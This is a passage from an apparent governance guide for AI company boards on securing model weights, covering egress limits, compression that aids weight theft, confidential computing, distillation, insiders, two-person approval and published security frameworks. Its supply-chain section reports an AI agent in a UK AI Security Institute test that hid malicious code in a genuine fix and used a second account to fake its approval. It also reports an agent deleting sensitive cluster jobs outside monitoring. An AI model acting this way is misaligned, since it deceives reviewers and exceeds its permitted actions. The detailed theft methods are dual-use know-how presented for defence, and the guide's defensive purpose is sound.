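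The limit on outgoing data can't be as low as the security team would like, because customers' answers leave by the same route as stolen weights would. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a service with 100 million daily users, each of whom receives ten pages a day in the text-only version. That adds up to 3 terabytes a day, so a single cap on the whole service would have to let out as much data as one and a half copies of the weights file every day. The company needs separate caps on smaller groups of machines. If it split the same traffic evenly over a hundred sites, each would need only about 2.8 megabits per second on average, and stealing the file through one site at that rate would take about 67 days. A thief who controlled several sites could finish sooner by taking a different part of the file from each.

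Limits on outbound data slow down researchers' legitimate transfers of datasets and snapshots. The company also needs an exception whenever it sends a new model to a cloud partner, and an attacker may try to use that exception. The board can ask who can raise a limit and whether a second person has to approve it. It should also ask which routes out of the building have no limit.

### How far a thief could shrink the file

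The bottom row of the table matters because of experiments by Brown and colleagues, who tested how much smaller a model's file could get if it could be repaired afterwards. AI companies commonly compress models two- to fourfold to run them more cheaply, but the compressed model has to work immediately and fast. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and use time and computing power to repair it later.

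Researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 1.5 billion weights, by replacing groups of weights with close matches from a short table of typical patterns. They then repaired it with further training on a billion tokens of text, about 0.014% of the amount used to train the original. The original scored 56.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing gives 25%. The repaired copy, at 1.15 bits per weight, scored 54.9%, while a copy made to that size with a leading conventional compression method scored 23.5%. A model with random weights scored 25.6% after the same further training, so the repaired copy's knowledge came from the compressed weights rather than the repair.

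Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression. Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold, but the difference hardly matters for setting a limit. It matters a lot whether the result holds for much larger models, and the evidence on that is mixed. A version of Qwen2 with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight. But it got only a twentieth of the repair training, so the drop may be due more to the limited repair than to the model's size.

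However, Brown and colleagues found signs that bigger models compress better. When they compressed Llama-3-70B (70 billion weights) 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight, the compressed weights still closely matched the originals. But the team did not run full evaluations of this model, and a close match between weights does not guarantee that a model still works well. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many weights as Llama-3-70B. A board should treat 16-fold compression of a frontier model as plausible but undemonstrated.

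How much a file shrinks also depends on how many bits per weight it starts with. The 16-fold figure is for a file with 16 bits per weight, while Kimi K3 already uses about 4. Compressing it to 1.15 bits per weight would shrink it from 1.56 terabytes to about 400 gigabytes, a roughly fourfold reduction.

A director should therefore ask which file size an egress limit assumes. Management might truthfully report that, at 10 megabits per second, a thief would need 18.5 days to remove the company's 2-terabyte model. But a thief who can shrink the file 16-fold would need only 28 hours and could finish in a single weekend. To keep the delay at 18.5 days, the company would have to lower the limit to about 0.6 megabits per second. A good answer gives the time for the smallest copy still worth stealing and explains how the security team arrived at that size.

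Brown and colleagues also estimated how compression affects a thief's chance of success. In their model, the thief has already broken into a server that answers customers and must hide the stolen data in its ordinary outputs. The theft takes *T* days, which is the compressed size divided by the amount the thief can hide per day. If the company has a fixed chance *p* of noticing each day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)*ᵀ*. They set *p* at 0.1% and assumed a model of 1.8 trillion weights, compressed 32-fold. Their small test model, compressed about 28-fold, scored 48.4% on MMLU after repair, about eight points below the original.

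With the highest amounts of hidden data considered, stealing the weights through a text-only service takes about 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with it. Compression raises the thief's chance of success from 0.2% to 83%. If the service also sends each user one image a day, the theft takes 118 days without compression and under four with it. Better monitoring helps much more against slower thefts. Raising the daily chance of detection to 5% cuts the thief's chance of success to below 0.01% for the 188-day theft, but leaves it at about 83% for the theft that takes under four days.

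These order-of-magnitude estimates leave out two things that favour the defender. A thief who moves more data is probably easier to notice, and monitoring could detect the computing work needed to compress the weights on the company's own machines. But a board can still learn from the comparison between text and images that a product decision can weaken a security control. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from systems that produce images and sound, so that the servers with the most valuable weights can keep a low limit.

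The researchers tested three defences that change the weights. Extra training to make a model harder to compress raised the thief's cost by only 3–10%. Another defence keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. The researchers found a way round it that took little computing power on one layer, though recovering the whole model looked much harder.

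They recommend the third, a forensic watermark, which is a hidden label in the weights that records which data centre a copy came from and when. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the label was still intact after a short round of further training. The team did not test whether someone could deliberately remove it. A watermark doesn't prevent theft, and it helps only if the company gets to examine the stolen copy. A criminal group might publish the weights, but an intelligence service would probably keep them secret.

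### Confidential computing and purpose-built hardware

Encryption protects a file in storage and as it crosses a network, but a chip normally has to decrypt the weights to compute with them. Confidential computing, one of RAND's measures for SL4, protects the weights during computation by running the model in an isolated area of the hardware. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running there. The AI company can restrict the decryption key to machines with the right attestation, which keeps out even the cloud provider's administrators. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would most improve AI security, and confidential computing ranked fourth in importance.

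Confidential computing has serious limits. Jain and colleagues point out that current AI chips control access to the weights in their main memory but do not encrypt them, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. Someone who can tamper with the hardware may therefore still be able to read the weights. The protection must also cover every machine involved, since one unprotected component breaks it. Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is free of flaws.

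According to Jain and colleagues, confidential computing adds about 10–20% to response times, and most inference still runs without it. They have some reason to stress the gaps, because they are promoting software from their own research that scatters the weights around a chip's memory so that a captured copy is jumbled. They acknowledge that this software aims only to make theft harder and that it fails against an attacker who controls the host machine.

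Gekker and colleagues favour confidential computing but describe practical obstacles to it. Companies have trouble managing the keys at scale, and security staff lack monitoring tools that work inside the protected area, so incidents there are hard to investigate. Researchers have similar trouble finding out why a model is misbehaving. Most of the work so far concerns inference, although training involves equally sensitive material. If management tells the board that the company uses confidential computing, a director can ask what share of the copies of the weights it covers and whether it covers any training.

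The more ambitious idea is a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the computing with them. It resembles the tamper-resistant boxes that already guard cryptographic keys, but it would have to contain something like a full AI chip. Gekker and colleagues see simplicity as its main advantage. The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions, only a few fixed operations for running the model. Even the best confidential computing, by contrast, depends on dozens of components, and an attacker who compromised any one of them could expose the weights.

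The complete device is probably several years away. Firms in the field estimate that tamper resistance against states will by itself take 18 months to four years. Gekker and colleagues suggest a target slowdown of less than 10%, and engineers still have to work out how to update the device without creating a security gap. A board can fund this research today but should not count it as protection. Even the finished device would have to output the model's answers, which reveal something about the weights. Brown and colleagues cite earlier researchers who recovered the exact final layer of a model through its public interface.

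### Tampering with training code, data and suppliers

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, classifies malicious changes to a model's weights as a critical safety incident, as it does theft. Several of the ten controls help against both, because a thief and a saboteur each have to get in first. Egress limits help only against theft, since a saboteur doesn't need to take anything out. Thiergart warns that a company sabotaged just as AI begins to automate AI research might never catch up. Covert sabotage could also be very hard to detect and set the company back only gradually.

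The basic defence for code is change management, in which the company records every change and someone other than the author reviews it before it runs. In May 2025, Anthropic named change management as one of the main security measures it had added for ASL-3, but it is not on the list of ten. That doesn't show that the company dropped it, because the list covers notable controls against weight theft. However, a director who asks only about those ten controls will hear little about tampering.

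The company can protect datasets and saved models with cryptographic signatures. Software computes a signature from the contents of a file, and any later change to the file makes the signature invalid. A valid signature therefore shows that nobody has altered the file since the company signed it, but it doesn't show that the file was sound when it was signed. Text from the internet, for example, may contain material that someone planted long before the company collected it. Records of where each dataset came from can't prevent this, but they let the company find and remove the planted material later and work out which models it affected.

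These checks slow down researchers, who may change the code or the mix of data several times a day. AI makes the problem worse by producing more code than people can review. Gekker and colleagues report that AI wrote about half of the new code at Google by early 2026. Having another AI model review the code is a weaker check than it looks, because models trained on similar data tend to miss the same mistakes.

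Companies can also check the finished system. Anthropic reports in its roadmap that it has a prototype that tests whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, which should expose anyone who swaps in a different model. As part of this work, it began signing all the text its models produce internally, and the signatures have caught one rare, harmless fault. This is encouraging, although a careful saboteur would be harder to catch than an accident. The check also can't detect whether someone corrupted the expected weights during training.

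Monitoring of development work is still incomplete. Anthropic aims to have comprehensive central records of its critical AI development by January 2027. ai.rud.is recounts a case from the August report in which an AI agent deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The monitoring system did not cover the agent, and Anthropic discovered the deletion only because the jobs were gone. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic extending monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

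A saboteur can get in through a supplier without breaking into the company itself. Training depends on outside chips, cloud operators, data-labelling firms and a lot of free software written by volunteers. Jain and colleagues give the example of XZ Utils, a widely used free program in which someone planted a hidden way into other people's machines. Anthropic includes supply chain attacks among the six categories it plans for, but none of the ten controls deals specifically with suppliers.

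AI models can now attempt such attacks on their own. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran tests with normal safeguards removed and internet access allowed. According to ai.rud.is, an AI agent in one test hid malicious code inside a genuine fix to a free software project, then used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved the change.

A company can reduce the danger by using fewer outside components, keeping its own reviewed copies and delaying updates until someone has checked them. However, delaying updates also delays fixes for security flaws, and reviewers may miss a flaw that a trusted supplier has hidden well. A director can ask for a list of the suppliers that could change what runs on the training cluster. This list is likely to be longer than the list of suppliers that can reach the weights.

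### Why distillation passes these controls

A company could put all of these defences in place and still lose some of its model's abilities to a customer through distillation, which uses the answers the company sells. The customer does not have to steal a credential or open the weights file. An egress limit will not help either, because the amounts of data are small. A billion tokens of text come to about 4.5 gigabytes, roughly a fifth of 1% of a 2-terabyte model. In Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), the only misuse case that involved Anthropic's strongest model families was distillation.

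The September 2026 NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of collecting billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since late 2024. The agencies say the companies used ordinary developer access, cloud providers and resellers, and spread their requests so that no single provider would see the whole pattern. They also say Moonshot used large amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If this is true, some abilities of Claude Fable 5, whose weights are closely guarded, are now in Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download.

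NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, which probably goes too far. Alibaba's Qwen2 was pre-trained on 7 trillion tokens, according to Brown and colleagues, so billions of distilled tokens can add skills to a model but can't replace building one. Some of the agencies' dates are also wrong or careless. For example, they say DeepSeek had distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but Anthropic released it that September. The general finding that rivals distil American models on a large scale doesn't depend on these details.

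The agencies recommend watching for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, and sharing information between companies. Changing the answers could harm honest customers who are wrongly suspected.

Anthropic applies a milder version to everyone. According to ai.rud.is, the company shows customers summaries of a model's reasoning and has a smaller model shorten the comments that Fable 5 makes between steps of a task. To test this, Anthropic trained other models on the resulting transcripts. These models gained clearly less in coding and hacking than models trained on the full text, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic calls these defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

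According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects theft of the weights to become more attractive as customer checks and defences against distillation make other ways of obtaining a model's capabilities more expensive. A board that approves money for those defences should therefore ask at the same meeting whether protection of the weights is keeping pace.

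## Insiders with legitimate access

An insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee, contractor or supplier, who misuses it or acts under someone else's control. Hardware keys, approved devices and network boundaries do little to stop insiders, because these controls let people with legitimate access through. A company has to trust some people with its weights, since somebody has to train the models and keep them running. But it can choose how many people to trust, and whether any of them could copy a model without a second person knowing.

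### Four kinds of insider

It helps to sort insiders by motive, because a control that works against one kind may be useless against another.

| Insider | Typical case | Controls that help most | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | A researcher copies a snapshot to an unapproved server to save time | Storage restrictions, narrow access, training | Staff find ways round rules that slow them down |
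| Disgruntled or self-interested | An engineer takes files to a rival or to a new company | Two-person approval, monitoring of transfers, quick removal of access | The engineer knows the systems and may know what triggers an alarm |
| Bribed or coerced | An outsider pays an administrator or threatens the administrator's family | Two-person approval, a safe way to report an approach, repeated vetting | The outsider can supply money, tools and perhaps a second recruit |
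| Planted | Someone takes a job in order to steal | Vetting before hiring, limits on what any one administrator can do | A state can invent a convincing past for its agent and wait for years |

Careless staff are the easiest insiders to defend against because they are not trying to defeat the controls. A storage system that blocks unapproved copies works regardless of the employee's intent.

A coerced employee is partly a victim and may want to tell the company, but is less likely to do so if they expect to lose their job, or a visa that depends on it. A board can ask how many reports of suspicious approaches the security team received last year. A count of zero could mean either that nobody approached the staff or that the staff don't trust the company to help.

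### The Linwei Ding case

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the theft of more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. As far as the court records show, he took no model weights. A competitor could use the documents to build better machines for training models, but not to run Google's own models.

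Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software for its data centres, so he was entitled to read confidential material about them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied text from Google's documents into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. He uploaded more than 1,000 files between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. About three weeks after the first upload, he received emails about a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, at roughly $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, and he did not tell Google about the job or the company.

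Google had many of the controls a director would hope to hear about. It logged file transfers to outside storage, checked whether employees' badges and logins placed them in two locations at once, and limited network access for staff travelling in China. Yet it noticed nothing until December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files from China to a second personal account. On 8 December he told an investigator that he had wanted the files as evidence of his work and signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies, but he did not mention the earlier files.

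Ding resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. It suspended his network access and searched his past activity only then, and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was more than 19 months old.

The evidence had been in Google's logs for most of that time, and Google did not look for anything else Ding had done until three weeks after first catching him. The statement he signed gave Google no protection. The US Department of Justice says that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, which means after he had signed it. Suspending his access on 8 December would not have prevented the download, because the files were already in his personal account.

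On three days in December 2023, while Ding was in China, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the office entrance so that he would appear to be at work. This may have been only a favour, but many security rules depend on colleagues refusing such favours.

The jury had convicted Ding on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. Ding received a sentence of a day less than one year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing,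 and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The evidence suggests that Ding was an insider acting in his own interest. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that Judge Chhabria found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The Wire China adds that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the material to anyone. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That should worry a board more than a brilliant theft would, because a trained spy would presumably have been harder to notice.

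The case is weaker evidence about how well companies protect weights, because a thousand documents contain far too little data for an egress limit to stop them. It is a much better test of how a company protects its research ideas.

### How two-person approval works

Multi-party authorisation, or two-person approval, is one of the ten controls on Anthropic's list, but Anthropic has redacted some of the details. A typical system would work like this:

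1. An engineer requests access, naming the model, the task, the reason and the time needed.
2. The software checks that the engineer may make such a request, then sends it to someone else who may approve it.
3. The approver compares the request with the work the engineer is supposed to be doing, and approves or refuses it using their own hardware key.
4. If the approver agrees, the software issues a temporary credential that works only for that task.
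5. The system records the request, the decision and what the engineer does next, in a log that neither of them can edit.
6. The credential expires, and the engineer has to ask again.

Step 4 matters a great deal because approval to run one test is much safer than approval to use the weights for a day, during which the engineer could do anything with them. The storage system must also refuse everyone who lacks such a credential, because a dishonest administrator who can open the file directly will skip the request.

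### How it fails

Most requests are honest, so approvers get used to saying yes. If 100 researchers each make three requests a day, and each request takes two minutes to read, reading them all takes ten hours a day, and before long nobody will read them properly.

Anthropic's AI coding tool asks staff to review certain commands before it runs them. Anthropic found this review weak against even simple attempts to make a malicious command look relevant, probably because hardly any of the commands are malicious. Reviewing a colleague's request is a different task, but people could easily do it worse, because refusing a colleague is more awkward than refusing a machine.

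The best remedy is to reduce the number of requests until approvers read each one properly. The security team can also add a few fake requests that an attentive approver should refuse, and count how many are approved. A board learns far more from that count than from a statement that the company requires two-person approval.

The rule also fails if two people work together. If any of 200 employees can approve a request from any other, 19,900 pairs could steal a model. If only five people on a separate security team can approve requests from the other 195, the number falls to 975. The software should also choose the approver at random. A thief with one accomplice among the five would then have a one-in-five chance of reaching the accomplice, and each failed attempt would leave a record.

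An intruder who has taken over two employees' computers can make a request from one and approve it from the other, unless the approver must touch a physical key. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, the AI agent used a second account in much the same way to fake approval for its own malicious code.

The administrators who run the approval software are the hardest people to constrain. They may be able to add themselves to the list of approvers, exempt an account or switch off the approval rule in an emergency. To prevent this, the company can require two people from another team to approve any change to the rule, and send the logs to a system that the administrators don't control.

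A mistake at Anthropic shows the danger of a single setting that can disable both a safeguard and its records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that disabled the filters on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. It also disabled the records of what the filters would have flagged, so the mistake went unnoticed for eleven months. The filters did not control access to weights, but an administrator who wanted to switch off an approval rule quietly would need the same kind of setting.

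### Vetting, logs and access that expires

Vetting means checking that people are who they say they are and looking for signs of risk in their past, such as false references, criminal convictions or serious debts. It is one of the few defences against planted employees.

Vetting is much less useful against people who change after they join. Google hired Ding in 2019 and he made his first upload three years later, so even a very thorough check at hiring would probably have found nothing. Repeated checks could help. Ding's contract banned outside work that conflicted with Google's business, but he did not tell Google about his two roles. A search for companies linked to staff with sensitive access might have found his start-up months earlier.

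Logs help only if someone reviews them or software flags the right events for review. The US Department of Justice says that copying text through the Notes application helped Ding evade immediate detection. Google's software may have been checking for company files leaving the network and missed new PDFs containing the same text. An alert for repeated uploads to personal accounts, regardless of the files' format or content, would have been more likely to catch him. The company also needs someone outside the administrators' team to review the administrators' activity.

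"Access that expires" can mean that a login session ends or that the permission itself lapses. Anthropic's hourly logins end the session, but the employee can log in again. To reduce the number of insiders, the company has to let permissions lapse unless a manager renews them. Otherwise researchers who change projects keep their old permissions, and the number of people who can reach the weights grows every year without anyone deciding that it should.

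A company should also end an employee's permissions early when it has reason to suspect them. Google left Ding's access in place for three weeks after it caught him uploading files, and for three days after he resigned. A company can suspend access to its most sensitive systems during an investigation without accusing the employee of a crime, particularly if it does so in every such case.

### What the law and the work allow

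A private employer cannot investigate its staff as an intelligence agency can. In the United States, a company needs an employee's written permission to buy a background report on them, and federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. In the European Union, an employer must have a lawful reason for monitoring staff and may not collect more personal data than it needs. Because the rules differ, a company with offices in several countries may be unable to vet everyone to the same standard. The board should consult employment lawyers before it publishes any promise about vetting.

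Employees' privacy is also a security matter, because a file listing their debts, family problems and relatives abroad would be very useful to someone looking for a person to blackmail. The company should collect little of this information and guard it as carefully as it guards the weights.

Nationality is a poor guide to who will steal the weights, because a foreign intelligence service can recruit citizens too. US law also prohibits most employment decisions based on national origin, with exceptions such as jobs that require a government security clearance. A company that denies access to foreign nationals, or only to those from rival states, may break this law. Some employees are easier to coerce because governments can threaten relatives who live under their control. This is a reason to offer those employees help, and they will probably report fewer threats if the company treats them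 as suspects.

In April 2025, Chhabria raised a concern about fairness in Ding's own case. He indicated that he would probably let the espionage charges go ahead but said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. A company can avoid much of this problem by vetting everyone with the same access in the same way and by investigating conduct such as undeclared outside work.

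The need to keep research moving also limits how strict access controls can be. A scientist who waits an hour for approval several times a day will look for a way around the controls, and may become the careless insider in the table. The least disruptive measure is to remove access that people do not need, for example by moving them to a service that lets them use the model without seeing the weights.

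### The contractors who obtained a key to Anthropic's models

Insiders at a supplier can be harder to control because someone else hires them. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic discovered that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, firms that supply people to write and rate training examples, were using its models without permission. According to ai.rud.is, they had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The models they could reach included Mythos Preview.

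Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data. But The Next Web reports that the route had been open for several weeks, and that Mythos Preview had been reachable for about two of those weeks. If management told its board only about the 90 minutes, directors would think well of its monitoring, even though an outsider raised the alarm.

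This may be the same incident as the April breach described earlier, although reports differ on how the users got in. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they combined a contractor's credentials with details from a data breach at the recruiting start-up Mercor.

Vetting of these outside workers had been weak. About 50,000 people worked on Anthropic's feedback platforms, and the vendors vetted them, not Anthropic. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. A company that vets its own staff carefully should therefore find out how its vendors vet theirs, especially if those workers can use unreleased models.

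### Who counts as a "sophisticated insider"

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections aim to stop "unsophisticated insiders" but not sophisticated ones. In a footnote to its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as people with persistent access to the systems that handle its model weights, and people who can ask for such access for a limited time. The definition therefore includes any engineer who works with the weights every day, whatever their skill, and excludes a trained spy in the marketing department who has no access and cannot request it.

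In a public online discussion, a critic and a member of Anthropic's staff disagreed about how many people this exclusion covers. The critic was mainly concerned about the companies whose data centres run Anthropic's models. The critic estimated that hundreds of people had both the opportunity and the motive to get at the weights, many of them employed by other companies with interests of their own, and thought that readers of Anthropic's policy would not realise it excluded these people.

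The staff member replied that the protections cover partners' employees who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. The staff member had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against this group, but did not know all the details of how it had checked its partners' controls. They also said Anthropic would still treat a theft by an excluded person as a security incident.

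The critic doubted that the protection was that strong, but conceded that the excluded group might be only tens of people if few of the partners' staff had authorised access. The critic thought this would be less worrying unless the group included the partners' top executives, who have the strongest motive. The two did not reach agreement.

The critic is right about the wording. Few readers would guess that "sophisticated" covers anyone who can ask for access, and the definition excludes everyone who has to go through two-person approval to reach the weights. Anthropic has been candid about the exclusion. According to ai.rud.is, the company kept it in August and said that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop such insiders. Whether the exclusion leaves out too many people depends mostly on how many of the partners' staff have authorised access, and neither side gave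 a figure.

Despite its similar name, RAND's SL3, unlike ASL-3, covers insiders with legitimate access. A company could therefore meet Anthropic's standard in full and still fall short of RAND's on this point.

### Figures to ask for

The most useful figure is the number of people who could copy a complete set of weights on their own. It should include administrators who could give themselves access or switch off any approval rule. Management should also count AI agents whose company credentials would let them do the same.

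| Figure | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Employees who could copy the weights alone | Ideally none; otherwise a list of names and reasons |
| Contractors who could do so | Who employs them and who vetted them |
| Staff of cloud providers and other partners who could do so | Whether the partner supplied the number or management guessed it |
| People who could do so with one approval, and people who can approve | Whether the two groups overlap |
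| Access requests last quarter, and the share that approvers refused | A very low share, which may mean that nobody reads them |
| Fake requests that approvers let through | Whether the company runs this test at all |
| People with permission who have not used it for 90 days | Why they still have it |
| Time from a suspicious transfer to a search of the person's full history | Hours or days; Google took three weeks |
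| Outside workers who can use unreleased models | How many of them the company has vetted itself |

Management should take these numbers from the systems that grant access, because an organisation chart won't show forgotten accounts or emergency permissions. If management cannot give a number for the cloud providers' staff, the board can ask what the contracts entitle the company to know.

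## How AI companies word their security claims

Anthropic's footnote on sophisticated insiders shows how much a definition can narrow a security promise, so directors of any AI company have to read its published promises closely. Most of these promises are in frameworks, the public documents in which companies explain how they will handle the most severe risks from their models. A director should check which attackers the company expects to stop, which RAND level it cites, if any, and which model ability triggers stronger protection. The director should also check whether the company promises a result, a list of controls or only an intention.

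### Five companies' promises

Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The table compares the July version with frameworks that the other four companies published in 2025. Directors of those four companies should check whether a newer version is now in force.

| Company | Attacker | RAND level | Trigger | What the company promises |
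|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Most non-state attackers, according to its risk reports | SL4, as a recommendation to the whole industry | Help with chemical or biological weapons; automated research | To keep protections at least as strong as today's |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Implied by the RAND level | SL2 to SL4 | Help with weapons, cyberattacks or AI research, among others | A recommended level of controls |
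| OpenAI, April 2025 | No particular class | None | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | A list of controls |
| Meta, February 2025 | No particular class | None | Help with a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack | Protection against theft, with a qualification |
| xAI, August 2025 | A motivated non-state attacker | None | None | A result it says it has already achieved |

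xAI made the boldest claim. It wrote that its security standards were sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its critical model information. Taken literally, this covers criminal syndicates with zero-days and dishonest employees, so it amounts to a claim of at least SL3. A director of xAI could ask who has tried to steal the weights and failed.

Google DeepMind recommended SL2 for models that help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. This wording is the easiest of the five to compare with RAND's work, although a recommendation doesn't commit the company to a date.

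OpenAI listed practices such as layered defences, access management and independent audits. An auditor can check whether the company has them, but not whether they are enough, because OpenAI did not say which class of attacker they were meant to stop. OpenAI had not yet specified any controls for its higher "Critical" threshold, and said it would halt further development of a model that reached that threshold until it had.

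Meta promised to prevent theft of models in its most dangerous category as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. If the board doesn't decide how much security is commercially practicable, management will decide it through the budget.

### Anthropic's standard in 2025

Anthropic has published more about weight security than the other four companies, so we can follow one of its promises through several versions. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3, its protection standard for models that might meaningfully help someone cause catastrophic harm. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force required the company to show that it was highly protected against theft by most attackers.

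Anthropic listed the attackers its security claim covered: hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, its own employees (except sophisticated insiders), and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, and state programmes that specifically target the company.

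To meet the standard, Anthropic had to satisfy four criteria:

- **Threat modelling:** work out who might attack, what they would want and how they would get it.
- **Security frameworks:** follow established security practice on access, suppliers and monitoring, and put roughly 5–10% of employees on security work.
- **Audits:** plan for outsiders to validate the threat model, for sample checks on whether controls work, and for regular tests by expert red teams.
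- **Partners' sites:** document how models running on other companies' systems would meet the same criteria.

When Anthropic activated the standard, it reported more than 100 new controls and said 5.2% of its staff worked in "security and security-adjacent roles". That percentage was close to the bottom of its range, and "security-adjacent" is vague enough to affect the figure. A director could have asked for the figure without the security-adjacent roles.

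The 2025 policy also specified what Anthropic would do if it fell short. It could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as storing the weights on an isolated network. If those were not possible, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until the standard was in place. Under an escape clause, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without equivalent protection, but a board still had a fixed test and a consequence for failing it.

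Earlier in 2025, Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its security claim. On 14 May it widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a minor revision to a footnote. It reasoned that the danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of talking a model out of its safeguards) than through theft. It added that so few employees could steal the weights that these employees did not significantly affect the risk.

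Neither argument is convincing. If one thief publishes the weights, everyone can run the model without safeguards, and nobody can patch it as they would patch a jailbreak. It is better if few employees are able to steal the weights, but a single one could still do it.

### What version 3 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3, a complete rewrite. The new version describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk from its models, and the attackers that the argument should cover. Anthropic had previously defined future levels of protection by lists of controls, an approach it found "overly rigid".

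Fixed lists do go out of date, as RAND's 2024 lists have begun to, but the 2025 standard was not really a rigid list. Anthropic had already made its ASL-3 requirements less prescriptive in October 2024, and most of the criteria above were broad headings followed by what the company "expected" to include. The precise parts were the share of staff, the audits and the consequences of failure. The July 2026 version includes none of these, so the board lost some useful tests.

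The other big change is that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does this because it thinks developers face a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to improve safety while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful developer loses influence. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

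The effect on weight security is clearest for models that could automate AI research. Under the 2025 policy, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would have required, at a minimum, protection against theft by states. Version 3 replaces that requirement with a recommendation that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". At that point, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, and have AI search those logs for threats. These measures could help a lot, but they don't commit the company to preventing theft by states.

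For models that could replace the few specialists able to design new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic again recommends roughly SL4 for the industry but promises only that its own protections will be at least as strong as ASL-3.

Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections match theirs. Anthropic admits that it may not have enough information to know whether either situation applies.

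Anthropic recommends "roughly" SL4 for automated research. Its goal is that theft of the weights should not make catastrophe significantly more likely, even when top-tier states back the thieves. But SL4 is meant to stop states' routine operations, not their top priorities. Anthropic does qualify the recommendation with "roughly", and it adds that security should depend on which attackers are outside a credible safety regime. A director should still ask why the company names SL4 for a threat that RAND assigns to SL5.

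### The argument about version 3

An Anthropic employee who led the work on version 3 of the policy said that the company had always been able to revise it, although readers could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself to pause. The employee also thought some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work.

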